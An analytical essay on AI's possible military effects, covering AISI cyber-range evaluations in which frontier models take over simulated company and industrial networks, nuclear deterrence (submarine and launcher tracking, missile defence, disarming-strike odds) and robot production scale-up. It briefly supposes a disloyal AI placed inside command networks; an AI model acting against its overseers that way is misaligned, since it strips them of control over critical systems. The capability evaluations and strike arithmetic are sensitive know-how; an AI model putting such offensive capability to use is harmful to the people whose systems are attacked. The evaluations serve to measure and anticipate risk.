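The most informative public tests come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its main simulation, The Last Ones, requires a model to take over an entire company network, a 32-step task that AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

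A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3. The newer Mythos also completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously solved this simulation, which focuses on industrial control systems. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 have since come close to completing all 32 steps of The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

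Dean forecast a hacking horizon of five hours for December 2026, which for a team of five is 25 hours of work in total. In May, AI finished a 20-hour attack more than half the time, so it is roughly on his schedule and perhaps a little ahead. However, that result comes from a single simulated network, which is a small sample.

The network was also easy to attack, because the model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. A nuclear command network is far better protected, and gaining access to it may take most of the effort.

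In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' 80% time horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI can't tell how long these two models' horizons are, because only six of its tasks take a person eight hours or more and Mythos Preview solves all six every time. AISI also limits how much computing each model can use, so its results understate what a government with a large budget could do.

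On 1 September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and said it would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. Either ability is much closer to a military threat than attacking an undefended company network, but the rating isn't evidence that Astra could disable many isolated systems at once and keep them down.

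The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI thinks AI models' hacking skills increasingly come as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. So whichever country leads in AI will probably lead in hacking too, and its rival will get better at hacking as the rival's own general models improve.

### How much a six-month lead would help

At AISI's February rate, a model six months ahead of its rival can handle hacking tasks about 2.4 times as long. Dean's poll suggests that an advantage of 10 to 50 times would be necessary to slow a rival's AI project by about a third. At the same rate, this would take a lead of roughly 16 to 27 months. (AISI and Dean define their horizons differently, so the comparison is rough.)

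For a six-month lead to give a 23-fold advantage, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's horizon doubles faster than that, about every two weeks between August and December 2027. The officials' fear therefore depends on an intelligence explosion. Without one, even slowing down a datacentre would require a much longer US lead than any of the 2026 comparisons between American and Chinese models found.

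### Does AI favour the attacker or the defender?

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite an old theory paper that they read as predicting that cyber defence will eventually gain the advantage as AI improves. A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. On average, there are 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) of these.

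Suppose a system has 100 flaws, the attacker and defender search for them independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker can use 9 on average. At 50% it can use 25, at 90% it can use 9, and at 99% it can use about one. On these assumptions, improving both sides' AI helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

An attacker's lead in finding flaws can delay the shift in the defender's favor. If the attacker finds 90 of 100 flaws and the defender finds 70, the attacker can use 27. If they later find 99 and 95, the attacker can use about 5. The model assumes that the two sides search independently, but similar AIs would probably find many of the same flaws, which would leave the attacker with fewer usable ones.

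It also assumes that the defender fixes every flaw as soon as it finds it, which armed forces can't do. A software company can update its product overnight, while a warship may have to wait for months of testing or its next visit to a dockyard. One flaw in the right place can be enough for an attacker, and in 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that Pentagon testers routinely found mission-critical flaws in nearly all the weapon systems under development.

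Vitalik Buterin, who expects defenders to win in the long run, accepts that if only the attacker has a superintelligent bug finder, the attacker will find plenty of bugs in the short term. But he points out that defenders can isolate the most important code and use AI to prove mathematically that it behaves as intended. He thinks bugs will persist in unimportant software, and where people haven't worked out exactly what they want a program to do, but not in systems that keep people alive. He admits this is more optimistic than the usual view among cybersecurity experts.

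Dean's best argument is that if millions of superintelligent AIs couldn't write secure code for a critical system, they would be much less capable than *AI 2027* assumes. A country whose rival gets those AIs first could still be vulnerable, but the argument suggests that the attacker's advantage would be temporary. He tentatively expects both sides to approach a "defense favoured limit" through 2028, within months of the largest American advantage in his forecast.

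Experience in 2026 is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the sceptics' reply that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and was launched without causing a catastrophe. That is some evidence about what criminals and hobbyists can do with a public model, but much weaker evidence about what governments can do, because they have good reason to save their best attacks for a war.

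### Which effects could arrive between 2027 and 2029

Forecasts that AI will drive theft and civilian disruption in 2027 to 2029 are easy to defend, since governments already carry out both without much help from AI. AI would let them hit more targets at once and find new ways in as the victim closed the old ones. Power cuts that used to last hours in one region could plausibly last days in several.

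The same dates are also reasonable for a cyber attack that degrades armed forces for hours or days, at least when the attacker chooses the moment. Russia managed something similar in 2022. Supply systems, contractors and commercial satellites are easier to reach than nuclear command. A few days of confusion could matter a great deal in a fight over Taiwan if the attacker's ships and aircraft were ready to take advantage of it.

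The claim that a cyber attack could disable a great power's nuclear command by 2029 is much harder to defend. The public tests use undefended networks, and the most similar real operation took years to damage part of one plant. Even in AI 2027, a fifty-fold US advantage in hacking doesn't stop a Chinese AI project. A cyber attack might still help a physical attack on nuclear forces by delaying the rival's response, but then the date also depends on other weapons.

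AISI plans to test models against active monitoring and real-time responses. Frequent success in those tests would support the early dates much more strongly than the current results do. The early dates would also be more believable if the length of hacking tasks that one country's AI could complete doubled every few weeks while its rival's AI lagged behind. An AI that could quickly work out how an unfamiliar, isolated system behaves from a few stolen documents would remove one of the main obstacles to a disarming cyber attack.

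Governments could also remove the obstacles themselves by putting AI into their command networks, where a disloyal one wouldn't have to break in.

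## When nuclear deterrents could stop working

If hacking alone can't disarm a great power, an attacker has to destroy the weapons before launch or shoot down the ones that survive. In the scenarios, AI helps with both by finding missile submarines, tracking mobile launchers and improving missile defence. Only one of these advances wouldn't be enough, because nuclear powers spread their weapons across several kinds of launcher so that no single invention threatens them all.

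China is the target in most of the scenarios. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that it has about 620 warheads, and the Pentagon expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* puts the American stockpile at about 3,700 and the Russian one at 4,400, with nearly 1,800 deployed on each side. China's long-range launchers are of four kinds:

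| Launchers | Number in 2026 | What protects them |
|---|---|---|
| New desert silos | 320, perhaps a third of them loaded | Concrete, numbers, doubt about which hold missiles |
| Silos for the older DF-5 missile | 18, rising to 48 | Concrete |
| Mobile launchers | roughly 110 to 140 | Tunnels, camouflage, movement |
| Submarines | 6, with 12 missiles each | The sea |

The figure for mobile launchers is what remains after subtracting the silos from Kristensen and his colleagues' total of 475 land-based intercontinental launchers.

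### Why 99% isn't enough

Suppose an attacker aims at 100 launchers and has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, and on average one launcher survives. At 99.9% the chance of destroying them all rises to about 90%. The more launchers there are, the harder it gets:

| Chance of destroying each launcher | All of 100 destroyed | All of 200 destroyed | All of 475 destroyed |
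|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 13% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 82% | 62% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

One surviving launcher can do more damage than it sounds, because some Chinese missiles carry several warheads. The DF-5B can carry up to five.

In practice the errors wouldn't be independent. If the attacker's software mistakes a new kind of decoy for a launcher, it will probably make the same mistake everywhere. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the attack works as planned, with each launcher having a 99.9% chance of being hit, and a 5% chance that the defender has a trick that cuts this to 82%. The average chance of hitting each launcher is still about 99%. The chance of destroying all 100 is now about 86%, more than twice what it would be if the errors were independent, but if the trick works, about 18 launchers survive.

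Correlated errors therefore make a perfect strike more likely and a failed one much worse. They also make the odds harder to know. If a series of independent tests produces no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3 divided by the number of tests (with 95% confidence), so an attacker would need about 3,000 flawless tests to trust a success rate of 99.9%. It could run that many against its own launchers, but those tests wouldn't include a trick that only the enemy knows about.

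### Finding submarines

Seawater blocks most radio waves within a few metres and nearly all light within about 200 metres, so navies mostly find submarines by listening for them. A modern missile submarine moving slowly at depth is very quiet, and differences in water temperature and salinity bend the little sound it makes. In the Foreign Affairs article *The end of mutual assured destruction?* (2025), Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that false alarms at sea are common and reliable contacts are rare, and that submarines are getting quieter while the oceans are getting noisier.

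AI could help most by picking out fainter sounds. The South China Sea covers about 3.5 million square kilometres. If each sensor could hear a submarine 5 km away, covering that area would take about 45,000 sensors, even with no overlap. At 20 km, about 2,800 would be enough. But if the sound spreads evenly in all directions, it is 16 times fainter at 20 km than at 5 km. Better software can make up for some of that loss, especially by combining data from many sensors, but it can't recover a signal that never reached them.

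The undersea drones Kokotajlo and Lifland describe would tail each submarine, so they would not need to cover a whole sea. All six Chinese missile submarines use one base on Hainan island, which makes tailing them more practical because the drones could wait there. The factories in *AI 2027* would be able to produce the few thousand drones that might be needed.

Keeping up with a submarine is harder. The power needed to push a vehicle through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so going from 5 knots to 20 takes about 64 times as much. A drone with enough battery for 30 days at 5 knots would last about 11 hours at 20, while a nuclear submarine can go that fast for weeks. The submarine would make more noise at that speed, which might help the next drone find it. The need for drones to take over from one another may be one reason to want thousands of them for a handful of submarines.

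The drones would also have to attack at the same time. A submerged drone can't use ordinary radio, and sending messages by sound is slow and might reveal its position. The attacker could set a time in advance, but then it might be unable to cancel the attack if one drone lost track of its submarine. Otherwise, the attacker would need buoys, cables or drones that surface regularly, which the Chinese navy would be looking for.

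China could respond with decoys that imitate submarines, noise that masks the sound of real ones, and its own drones to clear the area around the base. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect countries to keep their submarines in protected waters near home. Chinese submarines used to carry the JL-2 missile, which can't reach the continental United States from those waters, but the Pentagon thinks they all now carry the longer-range JL-3.

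Better submarine detection could hurt the United States more than China, because the United States keeps a much larger share of its warheads at sea. China is working on detection too, and an article by Singer in *China's Technology and Military* describes its growing network of undersea sensors. Britain and France would be even more vulnerable, because each normally has only one missile submarine on patrol. A rival that could follow that submarine might threaten most or all of the country's deterrent.

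A paper on OpenAI's website, *AI and International Security*, gives a slower timetable than the scenarios do. In it, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the science would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines, and before the last one is first deployed, the science would already be 50 years beyond what planners expected by the end of that submarine's life.

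Pruet and his colleagues present this as an illustration and avoid predicting dates, but it suggests how quickly a lead in research might matter. On the same assumption, knowledge that would normally arrive in 2060 would arrive in 2033. Someone would still have to build the sensors, put them in the right waters and learn what those waters normally sound like.

### Tracking mobile launchers

A mobile launcher is a large truck that carries a missile. It can hide in a tunnel, under a bridge or beneath a camouflage net, and drive somewhere else. Radar can see through cloud, unlike ordinary satellite cameras, but a satellite in a low orbit sees any one place for only a few minutes at a time, so the attacker needs many satellites or drones to keep watching.

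Each minute without a sighting makes the launcher much harder to hit. If it drives at 40 km/h while the attacker's leaders take 15 minutes to decide and the missile takes another 15 to arrive, it could be anywhere within 20 km of its last known position, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 5 km, covering the whole area takes about 16 warheads. Roads and mountains would reduce the number by limiting where the launcher can drive.

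If the launcher were 50 percent faster, the area would more than double, which is why Winter-Levy and Lalwani include faster launchers among the cheap ways to defeat better tracking. They also mention jamming, anti-satellite weapons, nets over roads, decoys, less use of radio, and false information planted in channels that American intelligence monitors.

AI is well suited to the analyst's part of this work. It can compare images, intercepted signals and reports from spies much faster than people can, and detect when a garage door opens at an unusual hour. The attacker would still have to build enough satellites and drones for continuous coverage, and missiles that can change course in flight as the launcher moves. If it had both, the launcher's speed would matter much less.

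It might also have to wait for the launchers to leave their tunnels. Kristensen and his colleagues think the tunnels are spread across such vast mountainous areas that no attack could stop China from retaliating with at least some missiles. That seems right for an attack during a crisis, when the launchers would already be dispersed and armed. In peacetime, though, China stores nearly all its warheads away from the missiles, many of them at a central site in the Qinling mountains. An attacker that found every storage site could do a lot of damage without tracking the launchers. Kristensen and his colleagues reply that a nuclear attack is unlikely to come without warning, so China would probably have time to put the warheads on the missiles.

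Even when targets can't move, it is hard to tell from above which ones hold missiles. The Pentagon says China has probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the desert silos, but Kristensen and his colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading. Governments have better satellites, but if they still couldn't tell which silos were full, they would have to attack all 320, and the empty ones would serve as decoys.

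### Intercepting the survivors

An intercontinental missile fires its engines for about three to five minutes, coasts through space for about 20, and then re-enters the atmosphere over its target. A defender can try to stop it at any stage, but faces a physical problem at each one that better software doesn't solve.

During the coasting stage there is no air to slow objects, so a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead. A missile can release dozens of balloons and put the warhead inside one of them. AI might spot small differences in how the balloons wobble or cool. The attacker could design the balloons to hide those differences, perhaps with help from its own AI.

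Stopping a missile while its engines are burning avoids the decoys, but the interceptor has to be close by. If an orbiting interceptor can reach any missile within 500 km in time, it covers about 785,000 of Earth's 510 million square kilometres, so the defender needs around 650 of them to keep one above any given place. China's Hami field has 110 silos within about 1,000 square kilometres. If China fired all of them together, the defender would need 110 interceptors in range at once, which means about 70,000 in orbit. Choosing orbits that spend more time over China would reduce that number, perhaps by half. SpaceX's Starlink, by far the largest satellite network, has roughly 10,000 satellites after seven years of launches.

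The United States now has 44 ground-based interceptors for long-range missiles, and it doesn't intend to use them against China. President Trump said in May 2025 that Golden Dome, a much larger shield, would be working by the end of his term in January 2029. A limited version might be ready by then, but building tens of thousands of interceptors would be a much larger project. Aschenbrenner envisions thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile, which would first require the robot factories in his scenario.

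Missile defence is a greater threat to deterrence when it faces only the warheads that survive a first strike. If a strike destroyed 99% of China's 620 warheads and defences stopped 90% of the rest, each warhead would have a one in a thousand chance of getting through. If the outcomes were independent, there would still be a 46% chance that at least one did. A new trick that defeated the defences everywhere would raise that chance, just as it would with the launchers.

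China is already working on ways to get past a missile shield. In July 2021 it tested a weapon that flew about 40,000 km around the world and came close to its target. China could also attack the shield's satellites, whose orbits are easy to predict, or build more missiles. Defense would then be expensive as well as technically difficult, unless AI makes interceptors cheaper than the missiles they have to stop.

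### Were arsenals vulnerable already?

Two American political scientists, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, think nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable long before anyone expected superintelligence. They warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* records them returning to the claim 17 years later. Their 2017 article "The New Era of Counterforce" makes the technical case. (Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.)

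"The New Era of Counterforce" (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that the two main ways to protect a missile are getting weaker. More accurate warheads threaten missiles buried in concrete silos, and better sensors threaten hidden ones. The paper estimates that the chance of a single warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9% in the mid-1980s to about 80% in 2017. For hidden missiles, it examines how satellites and drones could search North Korea's roads.

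If each warhead had an 80% chance of destroying its target, four aimed at the same silo would have a 99.84% chance, assuming their failures were independent. Attacking all 320 of China's new silos this way would take 1,280 warheads, most of what the US has deployed, and would have about a 60% chance of destroying every silo. Accuracy alone would still leave China's mobile launchers and submarines. The strike also assumes that China doesn't launch its missiles from the silos while the warheads are on their way.

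Lieber and Press are convincing about the direction of change, but less so about when a great power will lose its deterrent, because 20 years after their first warning no government has tried a disarming strike on another nuclear power. Countries that felt vulnerable had time to respond, as China did by building silos. North Korea is also a much easier target than China because it has far less territory and far fewer roads to search.

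Winter-Levy and Lalwani reach the opposite conclusion mostly because they set a higher standard, asking whether AI could make an attacker certain of success. They think hiding places, noise and countermeasures will prevent that. Like Fearon, they point out that America's far larger economy hasn't let it dictate to a nuclear-armed Russia or North Korea. Lieber and Press care more about whether an attacker could reduce retaliation enough to take risks or make threats. Both pairs could be right if AI weakens deterrence a good deal without ending it.

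Winter-Levy and Lalwani's case is weakest on how long countermeasures take. Chinese soldiers could hang nets over roads in days, but quieter submarines take a decade. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that AI might cross a threshold and then improve too fast for rivals to keep up. AI Frontiers makes this worry its main argument, and warns that a successful first strike could start and finish a great-power war within hours. If China were eight months behind in AI, it could probably see most new methods coming and copy some of them, but if it were several years behind during an intelligence explosion, its engineers might be defending against sensors they didn't know existed.

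### What Chinese researchers fear

China's military researchers are increasingly worried that the country's nuclear arsenal wouldn't survive an American strike guided by AI, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). The article summarises a review by correspondent Chris Buckley, published in the New York Times on 23 November 2026, that drew on more than 100 recent Chinese civilian and military studies and on interviews with experts and former American officials.

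Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, says China worries that the US could strike quickly as soon as any weapon left its hiding place or began to move, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？*, a Taiwanese report on the review. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing says the risks are a major consideration in China's strategic thinking. He lists AI reconnaissance, precision strikes and missile defence together, much as Aschenbrenner does.

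The most quoted figure comes from two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing, who think AI and other technologies could cut the time an American nuclear decision takes from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is a scenario in which only the decision gets faster, and the missiles take just as long to arrive. In the earlier example, a 90-second decision would shrink the area where the launcher might be from 1,260 square kilometres to about 380, and the number of warheads needed from 16 to about 5. That would help an attacker a lot, but only if it had already found the launcher.

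Fears that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence predate today's AI. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, describes a 2018 Tsinghua report which argued that AI could do serious harm without destroying an arsenal, just by making retaliation less credible. The report predicted that leaders would feel more pressure to strike first, and suggested attacking the enemy's sensors or deceiving its AI. But it also argued that AI-induced instability was partly solvable, for example by building silos that could better withstand a first strike, and that better reconnaissance might even reassure governments that don't trust each other.

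None of this proves that AI can find Chinese missiles. La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the New York Times reported fears and forecasts, with no official statement from Beijing. Military researchers everywhere also have a reason to emphasise threats, because doing so helps them get funding. The studies are good evidence that people who advise the Chinese armed forces take the problem seriously. They are weaker evidence of what Xi Jinping believes, although he did hold a meeting on military uses of AI in July 2026.

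The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese analysts are also concerned that AI could help an adversary find cyber vulnerabilities that could be used to disrupt nuclear infrastructure.

### Fear moves the missiles first

A government has to respond before its deterrent fails, because afterwards it couldn't retaliate. Building a new class of submarine takes about ten years, so the government has to act on what it thinks a rival may be able to do by then. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* sets out a similar framework, in which beliefs about technical progress, as well as the progress itself, affect the nuclear risks that countries take.

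China's expansion already looks partly like this kind of insurance. Kristensen and his colleagues think Beijing probably had several reasons for building the new silos, including protection against a first strike, better penetration of missile defences, and prestige. The Pentagon thinks China is also moving towards launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles arrive. In a 2021 exercise, a Chinese missile unit learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual drill was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch from where they were.

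Kristensen and his colleagues think the exercises and satellites could equally serve to disperse the missiles quickly in a crisis, and they see little sign that China has abandoned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Liang (2026) notes that China repeated the promise in a November 2025 policy paper and said it keeps its nuclear forces at "the minimum level required for national security".

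Launch on warning would make a disarming strike much harder, because the missiles could leave their silos before the attacker's warheads arrived. But it leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is real. In 1979 and 1980, faulty equipment and a training tape led American warning centres to report Soviet attacks that weren't happening. Two Chinese military institutes warned in 2026 that AI could amplify false data in a similar situation. An attacker might also plant such data.

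Keeping a human in charge doesn't fully solve this, because a president with 90 seconds to check an AI's warning may have little choice but to believe it. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Clubic reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a similar understanding between Xi and Trump on 20 November 2026, covering major military decisions that involve AI. But Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology told the New York Times that AI will shape all the information leaders use to decide whether to fire.

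The United States is reacting to China in turn. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes an American official who said in February that China may reach nuclear parity within four or five years. Kristensen and his colleagues see no evidence for that, and say that even the 1,500 warheads the Pentagon once projected for 2035 would be less than half of the current American stockpile. Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals* reports that nuclear advocates in Washington still want to deploy more warheads in response to China's. Nothing legally prevents this, because the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

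### Three separate dates

Confidence in nuclear deterrence has already begun to weaken. Chinese researchers were publishing worries about it in 2026 and earlier, and in *AI 2027*, American officials start to have similar worries in August 2027. The loss of confidence could become much worse between 2027 and 2029 if AI companies report that their models are speeding up weapons research, even before anyone has built a better sensor. Of the nuclear dates in the scenarios, the one for this loss of confidence is the most defensible.

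It's also plausible that nuclear deterrents will partly weaken by the early 2030s, even without superintelligence. The satellites, drones and image-reading software needed to track more launchers more of the time already exist in some form, and AI will improve the software fastest. North Korea's deterrent would probably weaken first. An attacker might expect to destroy more of the Chinese launchers that had left their tunnels, but would still have to expect retaliation from the rest. Submarines will probably stay hidden for longer, because the sea limits how much software can help find them and someone has to place sensors there.

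A credible disarming strike against China is much harder to fit into that period. On *AI 2027*'s original calendar, the robot factories reach full output at the end of 2028 and could build a few thousand undersea drones soon afterwards. Submarine patrols last for months, and a cautious government would want to follow every submarine through several patrols before risking its cities on a strike. If that took two years, the submarines would be vulnerable in early 2031, assuming China hadn't found a countermeasure. At about the same time, the attacker would also need to be able to track the launchers continuously and have a missile shield ready, and China may have more than 1,000 warheads by then.

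Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030 and allows for a few years of delay with robots, so the same reasoning puts his version in the mid-2030s. Pruet and his colleagues' illustration gives a date of about 2040. A strike before 2035 would need an intelligence explosion, fast factories and a rival that failed to adapt. No one has shown in detail how the attacker would know that it had found everything. Russia would be even harder to disarm because it has several times as many warheads and more territory. If AI progress stays closer to its 2026 pace, there is no good basis for giving a date.

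Governments could therefore stop trusting their deterrents five to ten years or more before anyone could destroy them. During those years a first strike would still be suicidal, but more missiles would be ready to launch at short notice, and leaders would have less time to check whether an alarm was false.

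## Producing a million robots a month

Factories have to build the undersea drones, satellites and interceptors that could threaten a nuclear deterrent. In both endings of *AI 2027*, those factories reach a million robots a month in roughly half a year.

American factories build about a million cars a month. *AI 2027* guesses that a tenth of those factories, once converted, might make 100,000 robots a month, or one for each car they used to make. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion by then, so it can buy the plants with a fraction of a percent of its shares. *AI 2027* gives no similar calculation for the other 900,000 robots a month. At one robot per car, making them would require converting the rest of the country's car factories.

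The industrial effort needed to build a million robots a month depends heavily on their size. A humanoid (a robot with arms and legs) weighs perhaps 60 kg and a car nearly two tonnes, so a million humanoids weigh only about 3% as much as a million cars. But many of the robots in *AI 2027* are new kinds of machine tools, metal 3D printers and laboratory equipment that can't move around, and some of those could weigh more than a car. The effort could therefore be huge or fairly modest, and the monthly figure is a poor guide to the size of the robot army.

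The speed comes from the scenario's guess that conversion would go five times as fast as in the Second World War, because superintelligences would coach every worker and stay in constant contact with every supplier. *AI 2027* also cites a remark by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest datacentres in about a tenth of the usual time. Kokotajlo and Lifland take this with "a massive grain of salt", and say they would otherwise forecast much faster growth. They are right to be careful, because Musk's team was filling an existing building with chips that other companies had already made, whereas a robot factory needs parts from suppliers who are trying to expand at the same time.

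### Twenty times today's output, or less than today's output

A million robots a month is 12 million a year. Factories worldwide installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11% from 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. The scenario's rate is just under 20 times this latest figure and about 22 times the 542,000 installed in 2024, which the federation reported in its *World Robotics 2025 report* (2025).

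Ordinary growth won't close much of that gap. ABC Color's *Cinco millones de robots funcionan actualmente en fábricas de todo el mundo* (2026) reports the federation's forecasts of 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025 and the United States installed 38,400. A million a month from American zones alone would be 12 million a year, more than 300 times what American factories installed in 2025.

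Industrial robots are mostly arms bolted to a factory floor, though, and other kinds of robot sell in far larger or far smaller numbers. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, estimated world output in 2025 for five kinds:

| Kind of robot | Output in 2025 | 12 million a year compared with that |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 750 times |
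| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | about 81,000 | about 150 times |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 21 times |
| Drones | about 16 million | three quarters |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | about 33 million | about a third |

World production passed a million robots a month some time ago, counting robots of every kind. The claim is impressive only if most of the robots are complicated.

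Humanoid output has been doubling every six months, and at that rate would reach about 64,000 in 2026. Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing and today's models can't do much useful work. They put more weight on quadrupeds, which companies already buy for inspection and security, and whose output doubles about every ten months.

### Willow Run, five times faster

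Ford's Willow Run plant in Michigan is the most famous example of a car company's wartime production. Ford broke ground in April 1941 and finished its first B-24 bomber there 17 months later, in September 1942. Ford made only a few dozen that year as it struggled with design changes and a shortage of workers. By spring 1944 the plant was making more than 400 bombers a month, roughly one per working hour.

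At five times that speed, the first bomber would have appeared after three and a half months, and the plant would have reached full rate in about seven months. If builders broke ground in mid-2028, they would reach full rate in early 2029, only slightly later than in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

The whole American aircraft industry gives a similar answer. These are approximate figures for military aircraft, starting from about 6,000 in 1940:

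| Year | Military aircraft built | Multiple of 1940 | Time since 1940 at five times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 19,000 | 3 | 2.4 months |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 8 | 4.8 months |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 14 | 7.2 months |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 16 | 9.6 months |

The world now installs about 50,000 industrial robots a month. A 14-fold increase would bring that to 700,000 a month after seven months, and a 16-fold increase would bring it to 800,000 after nearly ten. The wartime increase was larger by weight, because America shifted towards heavy bombers. So if the factor of five is right, a million a month by the end of 2028 is a little optimistic but not absurd.

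Wartime America is close to the best case, however. Denain and Rivière compared how fast production grew before and after several sudden jumps in demand. Their growth rates show how long a twentyfold increase would take if each ramp had kept going:

| Production ramp | Growth per year after the shock | Time to grow twentyfold | At five times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 times | 1.9 years | 5 months |
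| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47 times | 2.0 years | 5 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 times | 2.9 years | 7 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91 times | 4.6 years | 11 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7 times | 5.6 years | 14 months |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.32 times | 10.8 years | 26 months |

Only the first three rows fit within the roughly six months that *AI 2027* allows, and the fighters barely do. The last row is misleading for Ukraine itself, where drone makers grew from small workshops into an industry that builds more than 2 million drones a year.

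Artillery shells are the more worrying case, because they are simple and armies have made them for centuries. The US Army was getting about 14,000 large shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Three years later it was getting about 40,000, well short of the 100,000 a month it had aimed to reach by October 2025. The presses and filling lines were old, and the country had stopped making TNT in the 1980s. Some of the delay came from slow contracting, which a determined government could speed up. But a superintelligence with the same supply chain would still have needed to build an explosives plant before it could fill the extra shells.

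The date depends more on the factor of five than on any other number here. Suppose robot production scaled up as fighter plane production did, and the zones opened in mid-2028. At twice the wartime speed instead of five times, the factories would reach a million robots a month around the end of 2029. At the wartime speed, they would reach it in spring 2031.

Builders are already faster than Ford was at Willow Run, at least in China. Denain and Rivière note that Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. They think a new Chinese factory takes about six to nine months when money is not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. American companies take six to ten months to convert an old plant, and Ford took eight to ten to convert its plant in Louisville. Doing a conversion like Louisville's five times faster would take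 about two months.

Two months is imaginable for a single plant with all its machines on order, but harder to believe for two dozen plants at once. At the density that Denain and Rivière estimate, making 12 million humanoids a year would need about 130 million square feet of factory floor, or around 24 of Tesla's largest plants. That much building is possible. It would take roughly 48,000 construction workers and perhaps 50,000 to 145,000 people to run the lines, many fewer than the American car industry employs. Getting the machines and parts to put inside the plants would be harder.

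### Can a factory copy itself in a year?

The race ending also relies on factories building more factories. *AI 2027* projects that the zones' economy would double in about a year, even if it were cut off from everyone else. The human economy takes about 20 years to double, though the economies of very fast-growing countries such as China have sometimes doubled in less than ten.

The evidence for a year is a rough calculation about Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which has 4.5 million square feet of floor. If it weighed as much per square foot as the Empire State Building (365,000 tons over 2.77 million square feet), it would weigh about 590,000 tons. It makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons, so it produces its own weight in cars in about five months. *AI 2027* says "less than a year" to be safe.

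But a car plant mostly assembles parts that other companies make. The calculation leaves out the steel mills, chip factories, motor and battery plants, machine-tool makers, mines and power stations. If these together weighed five times as much as the plant, copying the whole system would take about 2.4 years instead of five months. Weight is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a tonne of chipmaking equipment takes far longer to make than a tonne of concrete. In addition, the Shanghai plant produces cars, which can't be used as the parts of another plant.

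Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, makes the same argument but fills in most of these omissions. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from all the others. An entry for aluminium smelting, for example, might list the ore, electricity and machining it needs. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds. From these tables he calculates how fast the whole system could grow if machines did all the work and nearly everything they made was used to build more machines.

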